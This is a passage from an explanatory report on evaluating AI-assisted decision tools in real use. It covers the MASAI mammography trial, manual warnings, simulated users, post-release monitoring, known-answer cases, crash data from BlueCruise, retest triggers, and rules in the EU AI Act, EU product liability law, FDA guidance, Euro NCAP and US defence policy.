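The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for almost 106,000 women:

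| | Procedure with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44%. The average fell from 2.08 readings per woman to 1.16.

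ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The evidence for a reduction is weak, because it rests on 82 cancers against 93, and the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the procedure if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers, and it passed that test. The trial therefore supports the claim that radiologists can do far less reading without missing many more cancers. The higher share of cancers found at screening is a further benefit.

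MASAI compared one complete procedure with another. Both groups had the same X-ray equipment, and radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read. The sorting of examinations, the scores, the marks and the instructions all changed together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The instruction to recall the top 1% could matter a good deal. In the interim analysis, it would have applied to about 400 of the 39,996 women in the AI group, and radiologists recalled 861 women in that group. Many of the 400 would have had further tests anyway, but the trial can't show how many.

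Other trials used AI in different procedures. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, sets three of them side by side:

| Trial | Role of the AI | Cancers detected, compared with usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Sorts examinations and marks suspicious areas | 29% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one of two radiologists | 4% more |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Supports a single radiologist | 13.8% more |

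The trials don't show that MASAI's procedure is the best, because they also differed in other ways, including the usual practice with which they compared the AI. The review includes a combined figure of 13% with a warning not to use it, because the trials addressed different questions. A fairer comparison would use one product in several procedures at the same hospitals. Transpara has more than one possible role. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study that added it to the two radiologists.

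A new version of the software can change the procedure even if nobody edits the instructions. MASAI used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with the newer 2.1 on old examinations. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. This apparent improvement did not extend to interval cancers, about 45% of which got the top score from each version. The hospital would also have to recalculate the threshold for the top 1%, which Lång and colleagues had set from the scores they observed.

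A factorial version of MASAI would have been impractical because dividing the same total number of women among four groups would have left about 45 interval cancers in each, far too few to compare. Researchers could instead test the parts on stored images, by having radiologists read the same mammograms with and without the marks, or with and without the 1% rule. Such studies can show which parts change radiologists' decisions, although they can't measure interval cancers. If the radiologists resembled those in MASAI, where 14 of 16 had more than five years' experience, the results would come mainly from experienced readers.

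### Varying the instructions and the procedure

The nurse study, the Oxford study and MASAI don't show how much a manual matters. To measure that, researchers have to keep the model and interface the same and give people different instructions, onboarding or warnings about the system's limits.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a suitable task. Participants look for traffic lights in blurred photographs, helped by a model that draws a box around any light it finds and shows a score. In one version, they also get recommendations on using the AI's answer. They press a separate button to submit an answer taken from the AI, so researchers can see when they say they relied on it. A similar experiment with the hospital tool could give all nurses the same scores and vary only the advice about when to trust them.

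The experiment would need to separate cases in which the model is right from those in which it is wrong. A warning can make people more suspicious of everything, including good advice. Suppose a nurse judges 100 patients and the tool is wrong about ten of them, all on beta-blockers. Another ten patients take beta-blockers and get correct scores. The numbers are again invented:

| Warning in the manual | Correct decisions when the tool is right | Correct decisions when it is wrong | Total |
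|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 84 |
| "The tool can make mistakes" | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
| "Scores may be too low for patients on beta-blockers" | 80 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 86 |

Both warnings double the number of errors that nurses catch. The general warning also makes them reject correct scores for all kinds of patients, so they make fewer correct decisions overall. The specific warning turns only one correct decision into a wrong one, because it gives nurses no reason to doubt the other 80 scores. If researchers measured only how many errors nurses caught, the two warnings would look equally good. The total number of correct decisions doesn't settle which warning is better either, since missing a patient who is bleeding may be worse than examining several who are well.

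Nurses forget some of what they read, so a useful experiment would test some of them straight away and others after a few weeks. It would also compare putting a warning in the manual with putting the same words beside the score.

Researchers can also vary the operating procedure. In the seven clinical studies that *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses, clinicians always judged a case first, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. In one study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel lesions. Having clinicians judge first lets researchers see when the AI changed someone's mind, but because every study used this order, researchers can't tell how it affected the results. A hospital whose staff see the AI's answer immediately may get different results. Testing this would require a trial in which half of the clinicians saw the answer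 first.

Some fields have few studies of people using AI tools at work. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed 13 reports on systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. Only two evaluated nurses and AI working together in a live workflow. The review recommends that future studies isolate what the AI's independence contributes and also test the complete path to the patient, including human oversight and the response to failures.

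### Can simulated users replace people?

A *simulated user* is software that stands in for a person in a test. For chatbots, it is usually another language model given a description of someone's symptoms or task. Simulated users are inexpensive, don't tire, and can complete thousands of conversations overnight. They also suit factorial designs because researchers can test the same simulated user with every combination of screen and manual, erasing its memory between tests.

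Testers often use simulated patients to evaluate medical chatbots, according to Free Malaysia Today's report on the Oxford study. The study gives reasons to be careful with simulated patients, because its human participants didn't know which details mattered and couldn't tell good suggestions from bad. A language model playing a patient is given the whole scenario and may well include every relevant detail. It has also been trained on a lot of medical text, so it may pick out the right diagnosis from a confusing answer when the person it represents would not.

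Simulated nurses could mislead the developer of the hospital tool in a similar way. Suppose they read the entire manual before every decision and remember all of it:

| Combination | Errors by people | Errors by simulated nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Old screen, old manual | 30% | 20% |
| Old screen, new manual | 20% | 4% |
| New screen, old manual | 24% | 18% |
| New screen, new manual | 6% | 3% |

The simulation correctly identifies the best combination. But in the simulation, adding the new screen to the new manual prevents only one more error per 100 decisions, compared with 14 for people. A developer who trusted the simulation would print the new manual, keep the old screen and get an error rate of 20% instead of the expected 4%.

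Researchers could make the simulated nurses more realistic by having them skip pages and forget what they read, but they would have to choose how often, which is largely what the experiment was supposed to measure. They could estimate these rates from data on real nurses using one manual and one screen. To find out whether the rates hold for a very different screen, they would have to test real nurses again.

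There is still a good argument for using simulations. If every new model had to wait for a trial with people, users would go without improvements or, more likely, developers would skip the trial. Developers can at least test each version with simulated users before release.

Like inspection, simulations are most reliable for questions that don't depend on how people behave, such as whether a chatbot's advice changes when someone writes "tummy" instead of "stomach". They can also help developers choose which few designs to test with people.

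Researchers should check the simulation against people before using it for anything more. They could run the same four combinations with simulated and real nurses, and compare the size of each effect as well as the ranking. If the results agree, the developer has some reason to use simulated nurses for small changes, such as the wording of a button. The developer would need to repeat the comparison if the model made a new kind of error or the screen were redesigned.

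As in a usability test, a failure is stronger evidence than a success. If a simulated patient describes every symptom clearly and still gets dangerous advice, the developer can start fixing the model before recruiting participants. If the advice is good, the developer still has to test what happens when a parent mentions a child's fever but leaves out the stiff neck.

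## Finding interface and documentation problems after release

Suppose the hospital tool's screen freezes on one alert in 10,000. A usability test in which 15 nurses each handle ten alerts has a 1.5% chance of exposing the fault. If 40 hospitals then use the tool on ten wards each, with 15 alerts per ward each night, the screen will freeze about four times a week across all the hospitals.

Some common problems arise only in ordinary use. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of how people use a system, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AI systems can also respond differently to the same input, so one that passed a test may later fail on the same case.

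Deployers adapt procedures to local needs. GAO's 2016 review *Aviation Security* covers how the US Transportation Security Administration trains the officers who screen airline passengers. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said many screening procedures left room for interpretation. Two of these airports had created their own training on whether to let through items such as bowling balls.

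Habits take months to form. A nurse in a usability test is responding to her tenth alert, not her two-thousandth.

An update can make a correct manual wrong. TSA once changed the steps for resolving a scanner alarm while new officers were halfway through their introductory course, so instructors had to teach them the new steps separately afterwards. Updates can also change users' habits. The NTSB cites research on a partial driving automation system whose later version steered for longer without interruption. Drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks with that version than with the earlier one.

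### Observation, logs, incidents and interviews

An observer on the ward may discover something no log records, such as night staff turning the screen to the wall because it lights up the corridor. But an observer sees only a few alerts per shift, and nurses may work more carefully while someone is watching. Wekenborg and colleagues propose recording behaviour in categories fixed in advance and asking clinicians a few short questions inside the AI system as they use it. They prefer this to long interviews because it could cover hundreds of clinicians, though they accept that every question interrupts work. A fixed question also can't reveal a problem its designers never thought of.

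Logs cover every alert and are inexpensive to collect. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York who received AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts, although the share rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the prompts. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review. The rise in use alone doesn't show whether the later drafts were more accurate or just better written.

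A hospital can add clinicians' judgements to the counts. In a two-month pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* asked 31 physicians to check AI-drafted notes for wrongly included, missing, invented and biased content, and to rate the harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it. These ratings are more informative than the software vendor's figure for how much text physicians edited, which the pilot also collected. However, the physicians rated only 356 of 7,545 notes and could report only the errors they noticed.

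Complaints and incident reports can expose problems that nobody thought to log, but they depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. A lack of complaints about the "Acknowledge" button may only mean that nurses don't know they have silenced anything. Asking for feedback doesn't fully solve this. A participant in a NIST workshop warned that people tend to ignore automatic pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

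In some near misses, someone catches the problem in time. Suppose a nurse is about to skip a patient because no alert has appeared, when a colleague mentions having acknowledged one for that patient earlier. The nurse can explain what she expected, and she has less reason to fear blame than if the patient had died. An interviewer should talk to her before the end of the shift, with a copy of what the screen showed. But near misses that nobody notices lead to no interviews, and they may be more dangerous.

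### Why a 95% acceptance rate can mislead

*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors, 141 of whom were using AI to write their notes. Of these, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The doctors who correct little may have a better product or simpler cases, or they may not be checking the notes.

The same problem affects logs of accepted advice, as it does approval rates for coding agents. Suppose two hospital pharmacies use AI systems that recommend doses, and pharmacists accept or reject each recommendation. In pharmacy A, the model is excellent and the pharmacists check everything. In pharmacy B, the model is much worse, and the pharmacists accept 95% of its recommendations regardless of whether they are right. The numbers are invented:

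| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Pharmacy A | Pharmacy B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 200 |
| Accepted | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong and accepted | 0 | 190 |

Both logs show an acceptance rate of 95%. Evaluators can mix in *known-answer cases*, whose correct answers they already know, to tell the pharmacies apart. If they add 40 wrong recommendations, the pharmacists in A reject all 40 and those in B reject about two. Evaluators also need to add some correct recommendations, because otherwise a pharmacist who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

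Known-answer cases can even help to estimate how good the model is in use. Let *q* be the share of its recommendations that are right, *r* the share of right ones that pharmacists accept, and *w* the share of wrong ones that they accept. Then

acceptance rate = q·r + (1 − q)·w

A log gives only the left side. If known-answer cases show that r = 0.98 and w = 0.50, an acceptance rate of 0.95 means that

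q = (0.95 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) ≈ 0.94

so about 62 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and pharmacists accept 31 of them. The estimate depends heavily on whether the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If pharmacists actually accept 80% of the model's own errors, *q* falls to 0.83, and they accept 133 wrong recommendations in 1,000.

### Known-answer cases in practice

Airports have used this method for years. *Airport Passenger Screening*, a 2003 GAO report, describes a system that places images of threatening objects on X-ray screens during normal work and records whether screeners identify them. TSA didn't use it at the time and had little information on how well its screeners detected threats. *Covert Testing*, a later TSA web page, says the system inserts images of bombs and bomb parts into X-rays of real carry-on bags at random. It had tens of thousands of images and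 regularly added new ones. Screeners can't prepare for the test because an image may appear at any time.

According to GAO, a screener who identifies less than a target share of the images in a month must take remedial training. This is reasonable if other screeners find the images that the screener missed. If nearly everyone misses them, the display or the procedure is a more likely cause, and evaluators should examine those before requiring retraining. Equipment tests can also leave out the screeners. In 2014, GAO found that TSA had assessed certain body scanners without including operators' ability to resolve what the scanners flagged.

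Planting false doses is riskier than showing baggage screeners false images of bombs, because a false dose could reach a patient. Evaluators should therefore use invented patients and make sure that the software cancels the order, whatever the pharmacist decides. They should also plant few cases, so that pharmacists don't become more alert than usual.

Where planting errors in live work is too risky, clinicians can review cases with known answers in a simulation. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a 2025 experiment in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The medical information service epocrates reports that the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts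 safe.

The cases should include omissions as well as false statements, because omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes. But not every omission is an error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts and found six omissions and one invented item, a splint. Five of six physicians removed the splint, and the least experienced left it in. When the same physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the six omitted items 58% of the time, which suggests that those items weren't very important. Evaluators need to agree on what a complete note contains before they count omissions.

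### Gaps in NIST AI 800-4

For NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories, one of which is human factors. This category had a wider range of problems than the others. It also made up a larger share of what workshop participants said than of what the papers covered, which the researchers consider a possible sign of neglect. They list five gaps, which the hospital tool can illustrate:

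| Gap | Question the hospital may be unable to answer |
|---|---|
| Too little research on how people and AI influence each other | Do nurses measure blood pressure less often because they expect an alert? |
| Limited understanding of what users intend or perceive | Did the nurse press "Acknowledge" to record the alert or to silence it? |
| Limited understanding of how users behave | Do nurses read alerts differently after six months? |
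| Little knowledge of who the users are | How many alerts go to temporary staff without training? |
| Too little use of data that systems already collect | Do silenced alerts cluster at shift changes? |

The researchers also say the effort of collecting user feedback is a barrier. Closer monitoring can cause harm because detailed logs may expose private information about patients or staff.

The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often these problems occur or recommend a method for solving them. It also doesn't specify how often to re-evaluate a system or what should trigger a new evaluation. One workshop participant asked how to keep documentation up to date.

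### When monitoring data can't support a comparison

Suppose one hospital reports 12 ignored alerts out of 40,000 in a year, and another reports four out of 5,000. The second hospital has fewer reports but a higher rate, 0.8 per 1,000 alerts compared with 0.3. Even the rates may mislead if the second hospital encourages staff to report every mistake.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators often treat data collected for monitoring or compliance as if it had been designed for comparing systems. It describes several ways such a comparison can fail. The recorded event may not represent the quality in question, or nobody may know how many opportunities there were for the event to happen. The systems may also operate under different conditions. Companies may record events differently, or control data that an independent evaluator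 would need.

Crash report totals are a poor measure of relative danger when companies differ in how they learn of crashes. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents with partial driving automation to the US car safety regulator, almost 70 times Ford's 35. According to the NTSB, 83% of Tesla's reports came from data that the cars transmitted to the company. Ford's cars didn't transmit whether an airbag had opened. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Differences between the systems may explain part of the gap in reports, but the NTSB concludes that the regulator's database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of such crashes.

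Lin and colleagues recommend an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect data to a claim. Evaluators start with the claim, then specify what they will count, how many opportunities there were for it to occur, under what conditions, how the data arose and what they will compare the results with. Developers should plan their logs before release, because they may not be able to recover missing information later. Lin and colleagues also want companies to disclose their methods and, where possible, let others repeat the analysis, because the company under evaluation often holds the most useful data. Their paper is a conceptual argument based on automated driving, and nobody has yet shown how well such contracts work for other AI systems. Its central point still applies to the hospital tool, because evaluators can't use a log of ignored alerts to support a claim about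 missed patients unless someone also records which patients deteriorated.

### What the BlueCruise investigators couldn't see

Missing records also make single accidents harder to explain. The NTSB attributed the two BlueCruise crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond, but its investigators had only fragments of data on what the cars had done:

| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
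| Main BlueCruise module | Did not capture the crash | Recorded two seconds before impact, with very low-resolution images |
| Continuous BlueCruise data sent to Ford | Ended five and a half minutes before the crash | Covered no part of the trip |
| Driver-monitoring module | Direction of gaze in the last five seconds | Direction of gaze in the last five seconds, and one image |

Ford suggested that a loss of power might have stopped the recording in San Antonio, but the car's hazard lights were flashing after the crash, and investigators never found out why the recording stopped. In Philadelphia, two seconds of data were not enough to show how the car ahead had moved before it swerved around the stopped vehicles. Investigators couldn't have determined whether BlueCruise was on in either car without Ford's help reading the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier to read it. No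 US rule required Ford to record the data.

The surviving records show how useful such data can be. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three short glances. Other data from the car showed that it had warned him twice to watch the road, 29 and eight seconds before the crash. Each short glance restarted the countdown to the next warning, so the system treated him as attentive. Without a record of his gaze, investigators might have blamed the driver alone and missed this fault in the warning design.

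The NTSB wants new cars with partial automation to record whether the system was available and engaged, whether it had rejected an attempt to switch it on, what alerts the driver received, and which components had faults. For the hospital tool, a similar log would contain each score, the age of the readings behind it, what the screen displayed, and who silenced an alert and when. After a death, investigators could then see whether the score was too low or an alert had been off since 21:40, though they would still have to ask the nurse why she silenced it.

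### Version control and retest triggers

A log entry is hard to interpret if nobody knows which manual was in use at the time. Developers and deployers can solve this by giving each combination of components a release number and recording it in every log entry and incident report. For the hospital tool, the number would cover the model, threshold, screen layout, manual, training slides and escalation procedure. Changing any of these would require a new number.

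The hospital and the developer then agree in advance which changes require which tests:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Spelling correction in the manual | Proofreading |
| New model behind the same screen | Model test on recorded cases and a check of every figure in the manual; a test with nurses if the model makes new kinds of error |
| New alert threshold | Calculation of the number of alerts, the share that are real and the nursing time they need; correction of the manual |
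| New wording or layout for a critical task | Usability test of that task |
| New instructions for a critical task | Two-way tracing of the changed text, then a test of whether nurses can follow it |
| New escalation procedure or handset | Trial on one ward, with observation |
| No known change, but nurses override more or fewer alerts | Observation and known-answer cases |

Small changes can add up without triggering a retest. If only a change of five points or more requires a retest, a hospital could lower the threshold from 60 to 40 in ten steps of two points without ever retesting. Each release therefore needs to be compared with the last release that went through the relevant test, not just with the previous release.

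Users of general-purpose assistants may not control or even know the model version. A deployer can ask the supplier for advance notice of updates or to stay on a fixed version. If the supplier refuses, the deployer can ask the assistant the same questions every day and check whether its answers still match the staff instructions. This will catch only changes that affect the answers to those questions.

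Staff also have to learn what has changed. At nine of the ten airports in GAO's review, officers signed a binder to confirm that they had read certain new procedures, but they reported that this didn't ensure they understood how to apply them. A signature in the hospital's training record doesn't ensure this either. When a critical task changes, the ward manager could ask each nurse to perform the new steps once. TSA requires officers who haven't performed a screening task for 15 days or more to complete training before they do it alone again. The hospital could use a similar rule for nurses who return from leave after an update.

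## What regulators and official test programmes require

A hospital and a developer can agree on retests like these in a contract, but a developer in a hurry may do only what a regulator or test programme requires. Some rules require only that a manual exists, so the hospital tool's forty-page manual would satisfy them even if half its sentences were false. Others set criteria for what the manual and the screen must contain. A few require tests showing that operators can use the system safely.

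| Regime | Must the interface and instructions exist? | Must their content meet stated criteria? | Must tests show that operators can use them safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Arguably, but the Act names no test with operators |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No separate duty | Courts consider them when they judge a defect | No, but test results can serve as evidence |
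| US medical devices | Yes | Yes, though FDA's criteria for AI are nonbinding | The law requires validation, and nonbinding guidance recommends testing with operators |
| Euro NCAP's grades for assisted driving | No, but they affect the grade | Yes, to earn points | No, professional assessors do the testing |
| US partial driving automation | No specific federal guidelines | No specific federal guidelines | No specific federal guidelines |
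| US autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, for major programmes |

### Instructions and oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties on instructions and oversight apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and certain systems in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The hospital tool would probably be high-risk as a medical device. A general-purpose assistant that drafts emails would not be, so these duties don't apply to its help page.

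*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where relevant, they must also explain how to interpret the output and how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

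Several faults in the hospital tool's manual would break these rules. The claim that the tool "monitors patients continuously" is incorrect, and the manual is incomplete because it leaves out a known problem with beta-blockers. The explanation of "Acknowledge" is harder to fault because it is correct. A regulator would have to argue that it isn't accessible enough on page 22.

Article 13 requires instructions that the deployer can understand. Here the deployer is the hospital, whose purchasing department might understand a manual that nobody on the ward could use. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's site, partly closes this gap by requiring developers to design the system, including its interface, so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and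 override its output, and stop it safely. A nurse who can't see that a patient's alerts are off can hardly monitor the tool, so the "Acknowledge" button might violate Article 14 even if it satisfies Article 13.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, Article 14 even prescribes part of the operating procedure. Two competent people have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both accept only 1%. But suppose that 5% of false matches look so convincing that everyone accepts them, and each reviewer independently accepts about 5.3% of the rest. One reviewer still accepts 10% in total, but two now accept

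0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or 5.3%, more than five times as many. Whether the second reviewer is worth having therefore depends on how similar the two people's mistakes are, which a deployer can find out only by testing.

### Does the AI Act require a test with operators?

The Act doesn't mention usability validation tests, but there is a reasonable argument that it requires something similar:

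1. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, testing has to ensure that high-risk systems meet all "the requirements set out in this Section".
2. The section includes Articles 13 and 14.
3. Those articles require instructions that deployers can understand and an interface that makes effective oversight possible.
4. Testing therefore has to cover the instructions and the interface as well as the model.

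Even if this is right, a developer could claim to have tested the manual by asking an expert to review it. Article 9 requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which sounds like a test of a model, but a usability test could also meet that wording, for example if it required that at least 90% of nurses can tell when alerts are off. The article makes testing in real-world conditions optional. Developers must also consider the training and experience they can expect operators to have, but none of this clearly obliges them to test the interface with nurses.

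The technical file that regulators see needs little detail about the interface. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page requires a "detailed description" of the system's elements and development but only a "basic description" of its user interface. The file also has to contain the instructions for use, an assessment of the oversight measures, and signed and dated test reports. The report of any usability test the developer has run belongs there too, but the file may still look complete if no such test was run.

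*Harmonised standards* are European technical standards that give developers who follow them a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. A standard on human oversight could specify a test with representative operators, and many developers would probably run one because following the standard is the safest route. But the standards are late, and the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give this delay as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected. Where no harmonised standard applies, Annex IV requires developers to describe their own solutions in detail, which leaves them considerable freedom in how they test the interface.

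### The new dates and the exceptions

The Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The official text on EUR-Lex sets the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
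| Products under the laws listed in Annex I | The hospital tool | 2 August 2028 |

The dates apply to the developer's duties in Articles 9, 13 and 14 and the deployer's in Article 26. Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a developer that has lawfully put one unit on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, provided the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

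This exemption could discourage improvements. If the hospital tool is on sale by July 2028 and its developer later rebuilds the alert screen, the new screen might count as a significant change of design, and all the new duties would then apply. Renaming one button is probably too small a change to have that effect. The developer would therefore have a reason to keep the old screen and make only minor changes.

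The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties where other product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties and systems this affects. Limiting the duties could make sense for medical devices, since EU device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error. But a developer of the hospital tool can't yet be sure which of the Act's rules on instructions will apply.

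One training duty already applies to all AI systems, including assistants. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act's first two chapters, which include the article on *AI literacy*, have applied since February 2025. Developers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the Omnibus, they now only have to "support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. A hospital could comply by offering its half-hour session, whether or not the nurses understand the tool afterwards.

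### Instructions in the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 governs compensation after a product causes harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, labelling and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the needs of its intended users. One recital adds that warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a patient came to harm after a nurse unknowingly silenced the alerts, the developer couldn't defend itself just by pointing to page 22. A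 court might also regard the poster that promises the tool "never sleeps" as part of the product's presentation.

The directive doesn't require usability tests, but their results can matter in court. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. A test report would help the developer's defence if nurses understood the button, and weaken it if they misread the button and nobody acted on the finding. Some companies may therefore prefer not to test, but they would then have little evidence to offer in response if a claimant's expert tested the button with 15 nurses and nine misread it.

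Courts must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. An omission from the instructions that violates Article 13 of the AI Act could therefore help a claimant, but Article 13 will not apply to the hospital tool until August 2028. For almost 20 months before then, courts may have to judge the instructions of such tools under the directive without the Act's criteria.

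The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, chiefly death, injury, damaged property and lost data. If a recruiter misread a score and rejected a job applicant, the applicant couldn't claim compensation under the directive for the lost job.

### What is binding in US medical regulation

FDA makes its most detailed requests about interfaces in guidance, which is nonbinding even when final. Developers can take another approach if it satisfies the law, but they then have to convince FDA's reviewers.

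| Source | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulations on labeling | In force | Yes |
| Quality regulation, which incorporates ISO 13485 | In force since February 2026 | Yes |
| Guidance on human factors engineering | Final, revised in August 2026 | No |
| Guidance on human factors information in submissions | Final, 2026 | No |
| Guidance on AI-enabled device software functions | Issued as a draft in January 2025 | No |

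The binding law prohibits false or misleading labeling. It also generally requires directions that allow safe use, though devices for professionals can instead carry information written for them. The quality regulation requires manufacturers of most devices that carry significant risk to include usability among the design requirements and to validate that the product suits its intended use. Most details of a usability validation test, including the figure of 15 participants per group, come from non-binding guidance.

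The draft on AI also covers risks that an ordinary device test might miss. Henry and Forton explain that it defines usability partly as whether people consistently understand, interpret and apply the device's information correctly. Developers should analyse what could happen if users rely on the AI too much or too little. One possible safeguard is to make users check the AI's work when its confidence falls below a set level. Some developers may also need to compare people using the AI with people using a similar device without it.

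That comparison matters because operators can perform every task correctly and still do worse than they would have without the AI. With the hospital tool, 15 nurses might all read the score correctly, and the ward might still find fewer deteriorating patients because the nurses have stopped doing their rounds. A usability test without a comparison group would probably miss this.

The draft also asks developers to describe every setting users can configure and how it affects decisions. This would give the hospital some warning of what happens when it lowers the alert threshold from 60 to 40. But FDA's guidance is addressed to manufacturers, so it doesn't oblige the hospital to test its new threshold or its escalation procedure.

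### Points for system names and manuals in driving

Euro NCAP, a European programme best known for its crash-test star ratings, has graded assisted driving systems since 2020. It isn't a regulator, so carmakers can still sell cars that do badly. But it publishes the grades, so a misleading system name or a weak manual can hurt a carmaker even if no law forbids it.

The 2020 scheme awards up to 100 points in each of three areas. *Vehicle assistance* covers how well the system controls speed and steering, and *safety backup* covers what happens in an emergency or when the driver doesn't respond. *Driver engagement* covers the system's name, manual and marketing, along with the information on the dashboard and how well the car monitors the driver. Assessors take the lower of the scores for assistance and engagement and add the score for backup. A technically impressive system therefore can't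 make up for misleading its driver. In the first round of tests, the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for backup, which gave

min(87, 36) + 95 = 131

and a grade of "Moderate". If its engagement score had matched its assistance score, the total would have been 182. Euro NCAP criticised the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's promotional material for suggesting that the car could drive itself.

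Tesla's score of 36 covers the name, driver monitoring and other items together, so it doesn't show how much the name alone lowered the result. It also doesn't measure what drivers believe, because professional assessors judge the material and test the car. Ford's own research before BlueCruise, by contrast, asked ordinary people what they thought the car would do. Euro NCAP revises its protocols regularly, so later grades may be scored differently.

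In the United States, carmakers have even less official guidance. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) wrote to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford, listing the "overall lack of federal guidelines" for such systems as a safety issue. It asked the department for guidelines on keeping drivers engaged, reducing complacency and misuse, and setting maximum speeds that match what a system can do. It also asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that warns drivers when they take many short glances away from the road.

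These recommendations don't mention tests with drivers, but they call for monitoring "capable of minimizing driver disengagement". A carmaker probably couldn't show that without data on real drivers. The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days. In the same letters, it recorded "unacceptable action" on an earlier recommendation to the department to define what crash data cars should record.

### Defence rules and typical military users

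US defence policy comes closer to requiring proof that operators can use a system. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to the whole Department of Defense. Its 2023 edition requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department must also establish training, doctrine and tactics for the weapon and test it under realistic conditions.

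Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before they are developed and again before they are fielded. For the second approval, the officials check that operators and commanders have adequate training and procedures and use them to understand what the weapon can and can't do. Human-supervised defences against incoming missiles are largely exempt from this review, so a modern Patriot battery might not need it, though the interface and testing requirements would still apply.

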